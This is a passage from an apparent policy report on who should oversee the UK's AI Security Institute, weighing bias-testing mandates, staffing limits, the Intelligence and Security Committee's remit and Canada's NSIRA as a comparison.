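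Giving the four decisions to different organisations would avoid some of this. For instance, the Equality and Human Rights Commission could choose a question about discrimination, AISI could run the test on an unreleased model, and the commission could publish the result after the launch. AISI would not have to rule on what counts as unfair, which was Kyle's stated objection to such work. Ministers would have to lift their exclusion of bias and pay for the commission's share of the work, because the commission says it is already short of money.

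They would also have to pay for AISI's share. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, for example by making AISI a research funder, although its alignment grants have made it one to some extent. About a hundred specialists cannot test every new model for hacking, weapons, deception and discrimination while also securing their own laboratory and advising other countries.

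Limited resources are a good reason to fund a wider mandate properly, but a weaker reason to refuse one. Testing a model for bias requires statisticians, lawyers and people who know how employers and public offices work, few of whom would otherwise work on cyberattack tests. The two kinds of research would compete mainly for engineers and for time with new models. If AISI took on bias testing without extra staff, it would have to cut other work, and critics who want more social research should say what they would cut.

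### The intelligence oversight bodies

Ordinary parliamentary committees can question AISI in public. The notice for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) session on 13 October listed de Zoete as a witness, after Byrne had complained about the wait for a meeting. It also listed people from four AI companies, but nobody from GCHQ. The agencies sometimes write to ordinary committees. The National Cyber Security Centre (2026) wrote to the Treasury Committee about frontier models in July, and the committee published the letter in September. But these committees do not normally see secret files, so they cannot easily check what an agency tells them.

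The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), whose nine members come from both Houses of Parliament, can see such files. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets it examine GCHQ's spending, administration, policy and operations, although the rules largely exclude operations still in progress. Its remit therefore covers the NCSC's side of any joint project with AISI.

The ISC can examine parts of government outside the intelligence agencies only if they are listed in a memorandum between the committee and the Prime Minister. The original memorandum predates AISI and covered units such as the Cabinet Office's national security staff. AISI's move into the Cabinet Office in July 2026 did not by itself bring it within the committee's remit. Burnham and the committee could add it without new legislation, but governments have been slow to make such changes. By 2022 the ISC was complaining that ministers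 had given security work, including the vetting of foreign takeovers, to ordinary departments without extending the committee's remit to cover it.

Adding AISI to the ISC's remit would let the committee answer questions that nobody else outside government can. Its members could ask whether GCHQ advised Kyle before the renaming, how often an agency has asked AISI to drop or delay a paper, and whether GCHQ has kept secret any flaw that an AI test uncovered. They could publish each answer as a sentence or a number. They would be much less suited to judging whether AISI spent too little on proofs about debate.

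The Prime Minister can require the ISC to remove material that would harm the agencies' work, and can affect when a report appears. The committee finished a report on Russian interference in early 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020. In 2025 it complained that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, which would be especially awkward if it investigated AISI, now part of the same department.

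Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has a wider legal remit. It can review anything CSE does and any federal department's activities that relate to national security or intelligence. If CSE works with the Canadian institute, as it hopes to, NSIRA can examine CSE's part from the start. It can probably also examine the National Research Council's part, because the government described that stream as covering cybersecurity and national security. It cannot review CIFAR in the same way, because CIFAR is a charity, not a department.

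NSIRA can see almost any secret file except Cabinet confidences, but it can only recommend changes. It is also slow compared with AI development. It began reviewing CSE's handling of software flaws in 2023, and what it published about that review in 2025 contained no findings. If a review began after a dispute, the models concerned would probably be obsolete by the time it ended, so NSIRA would be more useful if it set the terms of any joint work between CSE and the institute before that work began.
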